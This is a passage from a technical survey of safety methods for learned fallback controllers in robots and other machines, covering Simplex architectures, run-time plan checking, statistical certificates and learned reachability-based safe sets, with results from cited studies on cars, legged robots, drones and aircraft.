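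Successive calls in one trip aren't independent, so the engineer should keep only one per trip. The first is convenient because the fallback hasn't acted yet. The state then depends only on the main policy, the switch and the surroundings, so the engineer can collect such states before the fallback is finished. Later calls start from states that the fallback helped to produce, so if trips often contain several calls, the test has to cover whole trips.

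If one trip in 200 contains a call to the fallback, collecting 459 handovers takes about 92,000 trips. But the engineer can compare several candidate fallbacks on the same handovers, as Karg and colleagues did with their four networks.

The certificate holds only for the main policy that produced the handovers. If an updated main policy leads to the same handover states as the old one except in 5% of calls, the failure probability can rise by at most five percentage points, from 1% to 6%. This may be acceptable for a small correction, but retraining the main policy can easily change most of its calls, and a new test is then necessary. Each new test carries its own risk of a misleading sample, and these risks add up over the versions.

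The problem is worst when the main policy keeps learning while it operates. To handle this, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) splits the data at every update of the safe set, using one part to enlarge the set and the other to certify the result. The fallback can choose only among certified actions. It may use a learned estimate to pick the most rewarding one, so an error in that estimate can reduce performance but not safety.

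*RECREG* (2026) presents a harder case, in which the fallback learns alongside the main policy and the current fallback determines the estimated safe set. As the fallback improves, the set grows and the main policy may act in more states. The fallback is then called at the set's new edge, where neither policy has much experience. In *ProSh* (2025), the safety guarantee applies throughout training but includes a term for the error in the learned estimate of the fallback's safety. Under suitable assumptions, quadrupling the data halves this term. Such rates normally describe the average error over the states in the data, and these again may not resemble the states where the fallback is called next.

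#### Reweighting the old test

If new tests are impractical, the engineer can try to reweight the old ones using *weighted conformal prediction*. Each test case is weighted by the ratio of its state's probability in handovers to its probability in the test. The engineer then sets a limit on the fallback's error so that the cases above it, together with the new case, carry at most a share ε of the total weight. If the weights are right, the fallback's error in a new handover exceeds the limit with probability at most ε, averaged over the test samples the engineer might have drawn.

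For the car, 99 of 100 test cases have a weight of zero because they start too far from the wall. Ten thousand tests so weighted count as about 100, barely enough for a limit of 1%. Reweighting also can't help with states the test never covers. In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights, usually from recorded handovers, and an error in the weights invalidates the guarantee. An engineer with enough recorded handovers to estimate the weights well may be able to test on those handovers directly.

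A worst-case version needs only an upper bound on Γ. The engineer chooses an error limit whose violation probability in the test is at most ε/Γ, which guarantees at most ε for any handover distribution within that factor. For ε = 1% and Γ = 100, the test has to support a violation probability of 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 runs instead of 99. The guarantee also covers future main policies, as long as none exceeds the assumed Γ. This version seems most useful for small, gradual updates, where an engineer can defend a Γ of 2 or 3, for example.

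### Certifying the whole system

Certifying the main policy, the switch and the fallback as one system also avoids the mismatch. Each test run then includes whatever handovers the system produces, so they occur with the right frequencies. Hsu, Ren and colleagues did this in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* for a four-legged robot that crosses rooms using a camera. Its main policy heads for a target, and a learned fallback steers away from obstacles. The switch uses a learned estimate of how close the robot would come to an obstacle if the fallback took over after the main policy's proposed action.

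The robot first trains in a wide variety of simulated rooms, then continues training in *N* rooms drawn from the distribution it will face in use. Hsu and colleagues call these rooms the Lab and simulate them too. They only need to draw rooms from this distribution, not describe it.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) had already adapted to robots. The first stage produces a probability distribution over policies, *P*₀, and the second changes it to *P*. With confidence 1−δ, the average result in new rooms is at least

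(average result in the *N* rooms) − √( (KL(*P*‖*P*₀) + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*) ).

KL(*P*‖*P*₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second stage moved the distribution. The subtraction guards against overfitting, since a system that changed a lot to suit these rooms may do worse in others. The same rooms can therefore be used for both training and certification.

The results for realistic room layouts, with 1,000 Lab rooms, were as follows. "Safe" means that the robot hit nothing.

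| System | Certified share of safe runs | Share in new simulated rooms | Share in real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy with learned fallback | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Main policy without fallback | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The learned fallback clearly helps, and the bound held in every setting that Hsu and colleagues tested. But the certificate permits collisions in 29% of runs, far above 1%. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which subtracts 6.6 percentage points with 1,000 rooms and 99% confidence, even when *P* is identical to *P*₀. Reducing this to one point would take about 54,000 rooms. In a simpler environment, the certified share rose from 79.3% with 100 rooms to 91.1% with 1,000 and 91.7% with 2,000, while the true share was about 95% each time.

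Most of the shortfall in the realistic rooms is real, though, because the robot collides in about a fifth of new simulated rooms. The rooms are cramped and the robot is large. In one run, the switch called the fallback early, and the fallback avoided the first obstacle but then steered the robot into a spot near a wall that it couldn't steer out of.

*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) gives a similar bound for a whole system without a separate fallback. After training on 4,000 obstacle courses, a simulated drone gets through at least 78.45% of new courses on average, with 99% confidence. Testing the frozen system on new courses or rooms and applying the binomial formula would usually give a tighter bound. PAC-Bayes is useful when there are too few environments to set some aside for testing.

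The guarantee depends on the real rooms coming from the Lab distribution. Hsu and colleagues chose ten places in a university building that resembled their simulated rooms and ran three trials in each. The fallback system collided in four of the 30 trials. Even if the trials had been independent, this result would only show that the collision rate is below 34%, at 99% confidence. It is consistent with the certificate, but 30 trials are too few to confirm it.

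A whole-system certificate is also an average over homes, so the failure rate can be high in a rare kind of home even when the overall rate is low, just as it can be in rare fallback calls. If 5% of homes have glass doors, a system that is safe in 99% of all homes may collide in a fifth of the homes with glass doors. Because the certificate covers the three parts together, replacing the main policy also invalidates it.

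### Many deployments

A violation probability applies to one episode, but a fallback may serve in thousands. Over *N* episodes, the expected number of failures is at most *N*ε, and the chance of at least one can't exceed *N*ε either. If the episodes are independent and the failure probability is exactly ε, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

If the fallback's failure rate is at the limit of ε = 1%, the probability of at least one failure passes 50% after 69 episodes and reaches 99% after 459, the number of runs in the engineer's test.

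Suppose each of the 1,000 delivery robots in a fleet makes ten trips a day, and one trip in 200 leads to a single call to the fallback. The fleet then makes 50 calls a day. If the engineer tested the fallback on real handovers and certified a failure rate of at most 1% per call, the certified limit is one failure every two days on average. If the 1% comes from a test on general states, the certificate does not rule out failure on all 50 calls.

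For a 99% chance of a year without a failure, the failure probability per call would have to be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Certifying this at 99% confidence takes 8.4 million handovers without a failure. The fleet would need 460 years to collect them on the street, so nearly all would have to come from simulation, and the engineer would have to trust the simulator to produce the right handovers.

The risk of a misleading test sample, δ, doesn't grow with the number of trips, because all the robots rely on the same test. But the fallback also fails in the same states on every robot. A robot that takes the same route every morning may fail at the same doorway each time, while a robot on another route may never fail. The first snowfall of winter could bring the whole fleet into states that the test never sampled, and many of the 1,000 fallbacks could then fail on the same day.

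## Can checks at run time replace trust in the fallback?

A test certificate can mislead when the switch calls the fallback in states that the test rarely covered. A *run-time check* avoids this problem because it checks the fallback's plan in the state where the system needs it. The fallback submits a complete plan, a program simulates it from the current state, and the system carries it out only if the simulation shows that the plan is safe. The engineer no longer has to know how often, or in which states, the fallback is wrong.

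### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this idea to keep a system safe even when both of its controllers are faulty. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) The system always holds one stored plan that is safe for ever. A plan is a finite list of actions, and the system repeats the last one indefinitely, for example by keeping the brakes on. Each time step has four stages:

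1. The main policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan that begins with that action.
3. The checker simulates the plan. If it is safe for ever, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

Suppose we add a checker to the car from the first section, whose weak fallback needs 41.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At 45 metres from the wall, the main policy proposes holding speed for a tenth of a second, and the fallback completes the plan by braking at 4.8 metres per second squared until the car stops. Braking would start at 43 metres and leave 1.3 metres to spare, so the checker accepts the plan. At 43 metres the main policy proposes the same action again. The checker rejects this plan because braking would start at 41 metres, which is too late. The car instead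 follows the stored plan, whose next action is to brake, and stops 1.3 metres from the wall. The fallback is still weak, but the only effect is that the car brakes two metres earlier.

The proof is an induction on the stored plan:

- At the start, the stored plan is safe for ever. The designer has to provide this plan.
- Suppose the stored plan is safe for ever from the current state. The checker either keeps it or replaces it with another plan that is safe for ever.
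- The system carries out the first action. The rest of the plan is safe for ever from the next state, because it is the continuation of a plan that was.
- So the system always has a safe plan and never violates a constraint.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of either controller. The fallback can be a neural network, a planner that sometimes fails to find a solution, or a program stuck in an infinite loop. If a new plan arrives late or the checker runs out of time, the system keeps following the stored plan. The checker only has to follow one plan from one state, so the designer doesn't have to compute the safe set, which becomes intractable with many state variables.

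A checker that rejects every plan is correct and keeps the system safe, but it never lets the main policy act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem, which shows that the system carries out the main policy's action at every step if three conditions hold: each proposed action leaves at least one plan that is safe for ever, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every such plan.

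The theorem about performance assumes that the fallback meets its condition in every state, which a learned fallback will rarely do. When the fallback fails to find a plan that exists, the only result is an unnecessary intervention.

### Robots and aircraft

In one of Mehmood and colleagues' simulations, twelve robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers use MPC, and the experimenters cut the optimisation short so that the controllers would sometimes produce unsafe plans. The checker rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

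The simulated part of each plan covers only a few seconds, so the checker needs an argument for the time after that. At the end of a plan the robots move in straight lines at constant speed, and the checker requires that their paths from there don't cross. This condition is actually too weak. Suppose two robots drive in parallel lanes one unit apart, and the faster one starts five units behind. Their paths never cross, but the robots come within one unit of each other as the faster one overtakes. A correct test is just as quick. If *p* is the position of one robot relative to the other and *v* is its relative velocity, they are already moving apart or keeping their distance when *p*·*v* ≥ 0. Otherwise their closest approach will be

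√( |*p*|² − (*p*·*v*)² / |*v*|² ).

The mistake did no harm in these simulations, where the fallback tries to send all the robots outwards. But it shows that safety now depends on the checker, because no other component would catch a bad plan that it accepts.

The other case study uses simulated F-16 fighters that fly towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The fallback consists of neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues have good reason not to trust it, because they apply it to every pair in a larger group, and analysts have mostly studied ACAS Xu with only two aircraft. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the starting plan has each one fly in circles. The checker accepts a new plan only if it ends with wings nearly level and the distances between all the aircraft growing for several seconds. If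 the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, those distances keep growing.

The checker requires a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. With the check, the aircraft could fly much closer to their direct routes. The group of fifteen has 240 state variables, far beyond the five or six that exact methods for computing safe sets can handle.

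Computing time may still be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Checking one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft on a single processor would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new actions every two seconds. Without more processors, a real system would spend much of its time flying stored plans, which would still be safe but would give the main policy less control.

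### Checking a network that imitates MPC

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, apply the same idea to a network that imitates MPC. The network outputs the full sequence of planned actions, not just the next one. A single forward simulation then checks whether these actions satisfy every constraint and leave the system in the terminal set.

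When the network's plan fails the check, the system actually carries out the shifted plan used in the proof of recursive feasibility. This plan is the previous one without its first action, plus a final action from the terminal controller. If the network's plans fail at every step for a whole planning horizon, the terminal controller takes over completely.

If both plans are safe, the algorithm also compares their costs and picks the one with the lower cost, so the cost of the current plan falls at every step until the system reaches its target. An unchecked network doesn't guarantee this convergence. The proof holds however large the network's approximation error is.

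Hose and colleagues tested the method on the two-state coolant reactor that Hertneck and colleagues had used and on a quadcopter with ten state variables.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| How often the system used the shifted plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Computing time per step, with the check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |

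The reactor network was almost always safe on its own, but the system still used the shifted plan nearly half the time. The network's plan had a higher cost in 99.9% of these cases and violated a state limit in only 0.2%. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of rejections involved such a violation. In one simulated flight, the quadcopter hit a wall when it always followed the network. With the check, it used the shifted plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

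The method is about 10,000 times faster than solving the planning problem to completion. For the reactor, the simulation takes almost all of the method's time, because the network runs in only a microsecond. Hose and colleagues point out that their solver needed unusually many iterations, partly because it didn't start from a previous solution, so a well-tuned solver might narrow the gap.

The quadcopter network was trained on 9.6 million points, or about five grid points for each state variable, which is far too sparse for a coverage certificate. It produced a feasible plan for only about 72% of new test states, but the run-time check still made it usable.

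The tolerated error η is still useful, and Hose and colleagues train their networks on an MPC controller with safety margins. In states where a network's error exceeds η, the system may have to use the shifted plan. A designer can therefore choose η for performance and accept that the network's error will sometimes exceed it.

### Checking a policy by running it in simulation

A fallback may also be a policy that chooses its actions as it goes along. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) divides such a fallback into two parts. A *recovery policy*, which can be a neural network, is meant to bring the robot to rest, and a simple, proven controller then keeps it there. In a walking robot, for example, the recovery policy slows the robot from a run to a stand, and the proven controller keeps it upright.

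At each step the switch simulates the main policy's next action and then runs the recovery policy in the simulator for up to *N* steps. If the simulated robot reaches the proven controller's region without violating a constraint, the main policy may act. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. The robot rarely has to stop completely, because the main policy can take over again as soon as one of its actions passes the test.

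Bastani's method assumes that the model is exact and that nothing is random. A deterministic recovery policy will then do in reality what it did in the simulation, so the method doesn't store a plan. A policy that chooses its actions at random could pass the check and then do something else. For systems with random disturbances, where the assumption fails, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) has the backup controller store its planned path.

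If the recovery policy always failed, the robot would never leave its resting position. Bastani trains the recovery policy on states that the main policy reaches, so that it works where the switch is likely to use it. The previous section recommended this kind of training data for safety, but here the data only determines how freely the main policy can act.

### Checking against every disturbance

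One simulation is not enough if wind or rough ground can push the system off its path. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains a fallback and an adversary against each other in simulation. The adversary is a second network that chooses the most harmful disturbances it can find within a fixed limit, and the fallback learns to withstand them.

Hsu and colleagues use the learned fallback in the run-time check but leave out the learned adversary, because errors in the two networks have different consequences. A poor fallback makes more plans fail the check, which gives the main policy less freedom, whereas a poor adversary may lead the check to approve a plan that a real gust of wind would defeat. The fallback serves as an "untrusted oracle" that suggests a path, and a tracking controller steers the system back towards that path. For each future step, the checker computes a set containing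 every state the permitted disturbances could lead to. The plan passes only if all these sets avoid every obstacle and the tracking controller never needs more force than the machine can produce.

The test used a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst-case disturbance on a grid. From each of the 395 selected starting states, the main policy alone violated a constraint, but the learned fallback could stay safe.

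| Basis for the switch's decision | Safe runs under the worst-case disturbance |
|---|---|
| A learned estimate of safety, without simulation | 94% |
| One simulation against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Sets that cover all permitted disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The missing 1% comes from disturbances that the adversary hadn't learned. Across the whole grid, the learned fallback failed under the true worst-case disturbances in 10.4% of the states that an ideal controller could have kept safe. The simulation against the learned adversary wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states where the fallback failed.

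The theorem behind the 100% result covers 51 steps, about five seconds. For a permanent guarantee, each plan must also end in a set where a proven controller can keep the car safe, as in MPC. The proof requires a true upper limit on the error from approximating the car's equations with linear ones. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarge the disturbance limit by 5% to allow for this error. That margin is plausibly large enough, but this has not been proved.

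#### Walking robots

Covering every disturbance makes the checker cautious. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Gameplay Filters* that a filter of this kind intervened about five times as often as an ideal one. For four-legged robots with 36 state variables, they go back to a single simulation against the learned adversary. They trained the fallback for pushes of up to 50 newtons, then tugged a real robot with a rope and made it walk over irregular ground, which the training had not included.

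| Controller | Runs without a fall, tugging | Runs without a fall, irregular ground |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| With a learned estimate of safety | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| With simulation against the adversary | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Conditions varied between runs, and ten runs are too few to distinguish 7 from 4 reliably, but the improvement over the walking policy alone is clear. With the simulation-based filter, the robot fell three times, all in runs with tugs above the 50-newton limit, the weakest at 52.7 newtons.

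In simulation, the filter prevented a fall in 84% to 89% of runs with random pushes. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat it, that share dropped to 3%. They conclude that such a filter shouldn't be solely responsible for a system whose failure would be unacceptable.

Better training may reduce this weakness. *MAGICS* (2024) introduced a training method that provably converges to a local solution, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the method for competing robots whose networks receive 62 input values. At a local solution, small changes to the adversary no longer make it more harmful, but an entirely different disturbance still might.

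How a plan ends matters for these robots too. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, a filter that required every plan to end in a stable stance prevented all falls, even when it looked only ten steps ahead. A filter that only required the robot not to fall within the simulated period did worse than the walking policy alone when looking only a short way ahead. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a robot that has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only requires it to reach the far side often gets it across but leaves it vulnerable to falling as it lands.

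### Retraining the main policy instead

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) leaves the trusted fallback as it is and improves the main policy. While the fallback is in control, the main policy keeps proposing actions in the background. A simulator computes where each action would have led, and training penalises actions from which the fallback could not have recovered. Control returns to the main policy once the system is well away from danger.

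Phan and colleagues simulated a rover crossing a field of obstacles, with a fallback that brakes and then turns in a clear direction. The fallback took control in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the main policy about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the main policy alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. They also tried a deliberately undertrained controller for an artificial pancreas, with a fallback that switches off the insulin pump. After retraining, the number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from all 1,000 to zero.

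The penalty was essential. In a test on an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues also tried replacing each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and training only on the replacement. The resulting policies proposed at least one unrecoverable action in each of 1,000 test runs, while policies trained with the penalty never did. If training never exposes the main policy to the consequences of its mistakes, the policy may come to depend on the fallback.

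Retraining the main policy would invalidate a certificate based on sampled handovers, but not a proof that the fallback is correct throughout its safe set. Run-time checks also still work after retraining, because the checker examines every new plan, whichever version of the main policy led to it.

If a simple proven fallback leaves the main policy enough freedom to act, Neural Simplex seems the better choice, because the safety argument then involves no learned part. Run-time checks are more useful when no such fallback exists, or when the only one available is so restrictive that the main policy could hardly act.

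### Where the trust has gone

With a run-time check, a poor learned fallback costs performance but not safety. The safety argument now depends on other things:

- *The model.* The checker predicts the future with it, starting from the measured state. Both the model and the measurement must be accurate, or the checker must allow for their errors.
- *The disturbance bound.* The guarantee covers pushes, gusts and model errors up to the limit that the designer chose.
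- *The checker.* It must never accept an unsafe plan, and the part of the system that carries out the stored plan must work even if both controllers crash. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware.
- *A safe plan at the start.* A parked car has one. If the system starts in motion, the designer may have to compute one in advance.

Trusting a run-time checker and a model of the system is usually better than trusting the learned fallback directly. A classical proof also needs an accurate model, and a checker is often much simpler than a network with a million parameters. Engineers can inspect the checker line by line, and retraining the fallback doesn't change it. However, the main policy and the fallback now depend on the same model, so a single error in it can cause both to fail.

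### When the model is wrong

Suppose the checker assumes the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the car can only brake at 4. At 41 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the checker calculates a stopping distance of 40 metres and approves the plan, but the car needs 50. The car starts braking, and for the next two steps the checker still predicts that it will stop in time. At the third step the measured speed is too high for any plan to pass. By then the car is 35 metres from the wall and needs 44 metres to stop. It hits the wall at 8.5 metres per second, even though the fallback braked as hard as it could.

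The induction fails at the first step of braking because the rest of the stored plan is safe when started from the state the model predicted, and the car is in a different one. Checking again reveals the error but doesn't restore the lost distance. Hose and colleagues leave handling such model errors to future work, so their 100% applies when the real system behaves exactly like the simulated one. The fifteen F-16s passed with half a foot to spare, and a light gust could have used up that margin.

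Hobbs and colleagues recommend a model that includes its own uncertainty. The checker could require that the car be able to stop at every braking strength between 4 and 5. The car would then have to start braking 50 metres from the wall, even on a dry road. On ice, where its braking strength might be only 1, it would need 200 metres. The designer has to decide which conditions to cover, and the guarantee holds only under those conditions.

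Uncertainty also accumulates along a plan. In one test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed disturbances of up to 0.02 in each component of position and velocity at every step. After twelve steps, a robot could be about 0.64 units off in each direction, so two robots could be 1.27 units closer in one direction than planned. Computing the possible positions took only about two milliseconds, but the planned paths have to stay much farther apart. If the disturbances never stop, the error of a fixed list of actions keeps growing, so a permanent guarantee requires a controller that corrects the error, such as Bastani's proven controller near the resting position.

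Sometimes the model used to predict the system's behaviour is itself learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn this behaviour from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The main policy may act only if the predicted recovery path leads back to a proven safe region even after allowing for this uncertainty. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty. If each check has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 1,000 checks is wrong may be as high as 10%.

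*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) goes further and trains a safety filter entirely on futures imagined by a learned world model. Training cuts off an imagined future once it reaches states that the data don't support. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on the world model's own representation to detect unfamiliar states, so an engineer who distrusts a learned fallback would still have to trust a learned world model.

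### What the method requires of a task

A robot's action takes effect immediately, so a run-time checker has to predict its consequences, which requires a simulator that is accurate and much faster than real time. Some tasks don't need a simulator. In Sha's sorting example, a program can check the finished output directly, because a wrongly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it. For most language tasks, no adequate simulator exists.

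A checker must also be able to recognise failure. It can easily calculate the distance between two aircraft, but it can't easily determine whether a robot has frightened a child. It can't protect against a harm that its designer left out of the checks.

Finally, the system needs a safe state to fall back to. A car can stop, a drone can land, and an aircraft can circle while it has fuel. The artificial pancreas is a harder case because switching off the pump doesn't remove the insulin already in the patient's body. The checker therefore has to predict the effect of every dose before the pump delivers it, and the prediction is only as accurate as the model of that patient.

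## What if the rule that decides when to switch is learned too?

A run-time check has to simulate a whole plan before every action. A learned switch instead uses a network to estimate whether the fallback could still recover, which takes much less computing. But if the estimate is wrong, the main policy can take the system to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. In Hsu and colleagues' race car simulations, such a switch was less reliable than one that used simulation.

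### Learning which states are safe

Many learned switches come from *reachability analysis*, which works backwards from failures to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. Let *l*(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The *value function* *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the system will have from state *x* onward if it acts as well as possible.

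For the car in the first section, *V* is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second and 43 metres from the wall, *V* is 3, because the car can stop three metres short. At 39 metres, *V* is −1, and a crash is unavoidable.

This one function provides all three parts of a Simplex design. The safe set contains the states where *V* is at least zero. The switch lets the main policy act if *V* will still be at least zero in the next state. The fallback chooses the action that leads to the highest *V*.

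The value function satisfies an equation that links each state to the next:

*V*(*x*) = min { *l*(*x*), max over actions of *V*(next state) }.

The classical method solves this equation, or its continuous-time version, on a grid. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, needed about 159 million grid points for a car with five state variables and put the practical limit at about six.

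*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network by penalising it wherever its output violates the equation, so nobody has to supply solved examples. The network first learns the value at the final moment, which is the current margin because no time remains, and then works back to earlier times. Its neurons use sine functions because the fallback needs accurate slopes as well as accurate values.

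On a pursuit problem with three state variables, the learned unsafe set differed from the true one by 0.43% of the volume. Training took 16 hours for this problem and 25 hours for one with ten variables, far more variables than grid-based methods can handle. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical guarantees difficult.

#### Barrier functions and predictive filters

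A *control barrier function* *h* also marks safe states with values of at least zero, but it limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. For example, it may require *h* in the next state to be at least 0.9 times its current value. The switch then looks for the permitted action closest to what the main policy proposed, which gives smoother motion than a sudden handover.

Engineers can derive some barrier functions by hand, but these can be wrong too. In Wang, Cohen and colleagues' race car example, one standard construction did not account for the limits on acceleration and steering, and its "safe" set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track.

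*State-action control barrier functions* (2023) proves that a learned barrier function keeps the system safe if its error is small enough everywhere. It justifies part of this assumption by noting that a continuous network has a bounded error on any bounded region. The designer still has to show that the bound is small enough, which requires the kind of certificate described in the third section.

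A *predictive safety filter* solves a planning problem to check whether a safe plan exists. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) replaces part of this calculation with a neural network, so computing time no longer depends on the planning horizon. The paper proves that the system converges to a region around the safe set, and the size of that region depends on the network's error. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) proves a related stability result that also covers outside disturbances. Under both results the system may settle slightly outside the safe set, so the designer needs a margin between that set and any real obstacle.

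#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a neural network estimates the state from camera images, the switching rule also has to check whether the estimate is reliable. An anomaly detector gives each input a score that should rise when the input looks unlike the training data. One common detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the state estimate is wrong, so the engineer has to measure how well the score predicts errors in the estimate.

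### False-safe errors and false alarms

A learned switch can call an unsafe state safe, or a safe state unsafe. Only the false-safe error breaks the induction.

Suppose the learned value for the car is two metres too high. At 41 metres from the wall, the main policy proposes holding the car's speed, which would leave 39 metres. The true value at 39 metres is −1, but the network outputs +1, so the switch accepts the proposal. At the next check the switch calls the fallback, which brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at about 3 metres per second. Line 2 of the induction has failed even though the fallback worked correctly.

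If the learned value is two metres too low instead, the switch intervenes at 43 metres and the car stops three metres short, which reduces performance somewhat. The induction still holds if we apply it to the fallback's true safe set *S*. The main policy only moves to states that the switch accepts, and these all lie in *S*. The fallback then keeps the car in *S*, though it may leave the smaller learned set.

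False alarms are therefore harmless only if the fallback is safe wherever it takes over. For example, a drone that lands whenever its camera seems unreliable may land on a busy road.

### Shrinking the learned set until it passes

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct a learned value function by raising the threshold for calling a state safe. The ideal threshold, δ, is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned fallback fails. (This δ is a threshold, not the δ in the confidence 1−δ.) Every state with a higher value is then safe under that fallback. Nobody can search all states for δ, so they estimate it from random samples:

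1. Draw *N* random states from the current learned safe set.
2. Simulate the learned fallback from each one for the whole time horizon.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed starting states, which removes them and everything below them from the set.
4. Repeat with new samples until no run fails.

They set the violation probability at 0.1% and the risk of a misleading sample at 10⁻¹⁶. Their formula then requires 75,683 runs per round, and the procedure usually finished in three or four rounds.

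This test also repeats until it passes, and their proof covers only the last round. The flaw is harmless here because the formula requires about twice as many runs as the exact binomial bound. A set at the 0.1% limit would pass any one round with a probability of about 10⁻³³, so its chance of passing would still be negligible after a few extra rounds.

To see how the method handles a poorly trained network, Lin and Bansal trained one for a car with three state variables for 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. Its learned safe set included some unsafe states. After the correction, a separate test of a million states found a violation rate of 3 in a million. But the errors were concentrated around one direction of travel, while the higher threshold removed safe states in every direction. When they trained another network to group states by their likely errors and corrected each group separately,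 the certified set grew by 35%.

Another example had three cars that had to avoid each other, with nine state variables among them. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set, and 5 of a million new samples were violations.

### Allowing some failures

A few isolated errors can force this method to discard a large part of the set. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows some runs to fail. The "tube" is the set of states from which the system will fail within the time horizon, and the learned safe set is everything outside it.

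The engineer fixes a learned safe set, draws *N* independent states from it, simulates the learned fallback from each and counts the failures, *k*. The theorem uses *N* and *k* in the binomial formula from the section on random testing to give a limit ε on the share of the learned safe set that is unsafe. Lin and Bansal derive this limit from both scenario optimisation and conformal prediction, and show that the second derivation reduces to the first.

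The theorem as stated limits the share of states from which *no* policy could avoid failure, but its proof gives a more useful limit on the share from which the *learned fallback* fails. The switching rule needs the second limit because switching to the fallback doesn't help if only some other controller could recover.

For the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. This certifies, at 90% confidence, that the fallback is safe when started from 99.979% of the set. Reducing the risk of a misleading sample to 10⁻¹⁶ lowers the certified share only to about 99.973%.

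Allowing failures also lets the engineer keep a larger set. In the same example, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the set's volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81, but made the permitted share of unsafe states 26 times as high. This may be a good trade for a fallback that rarely acts, but the engineer first has to know where the additional unsafe states are.

Retraining can improve the set. Lin and Bansal trained their networks further on simulated results of the learned fallback, weighting false-safe errors a thousand times as heavily as overcautious ones. They then compared the largest sets they could certify at 99.99% safety.

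| System | State variables | Certified volume before | Certified volume after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original network's safe set was useless at this safety level, although its fallback could land the rocket from many states. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) addresses the same mismatch between a state's learned value and the result the learned policy achieves from that state. Tabbara uses conformal prediction to bound the difference and also tests groups of independently trained value functions as the switch.

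Other methods use the same kind of threshold. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts such a correction from a learned barrier function, and *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats every learned safe set as a candidate until it passes this kind of test.

### Why a mostly safe set is not invariant

A limit on the share of bad states is much weaker than invariance, because the system may move towards them.

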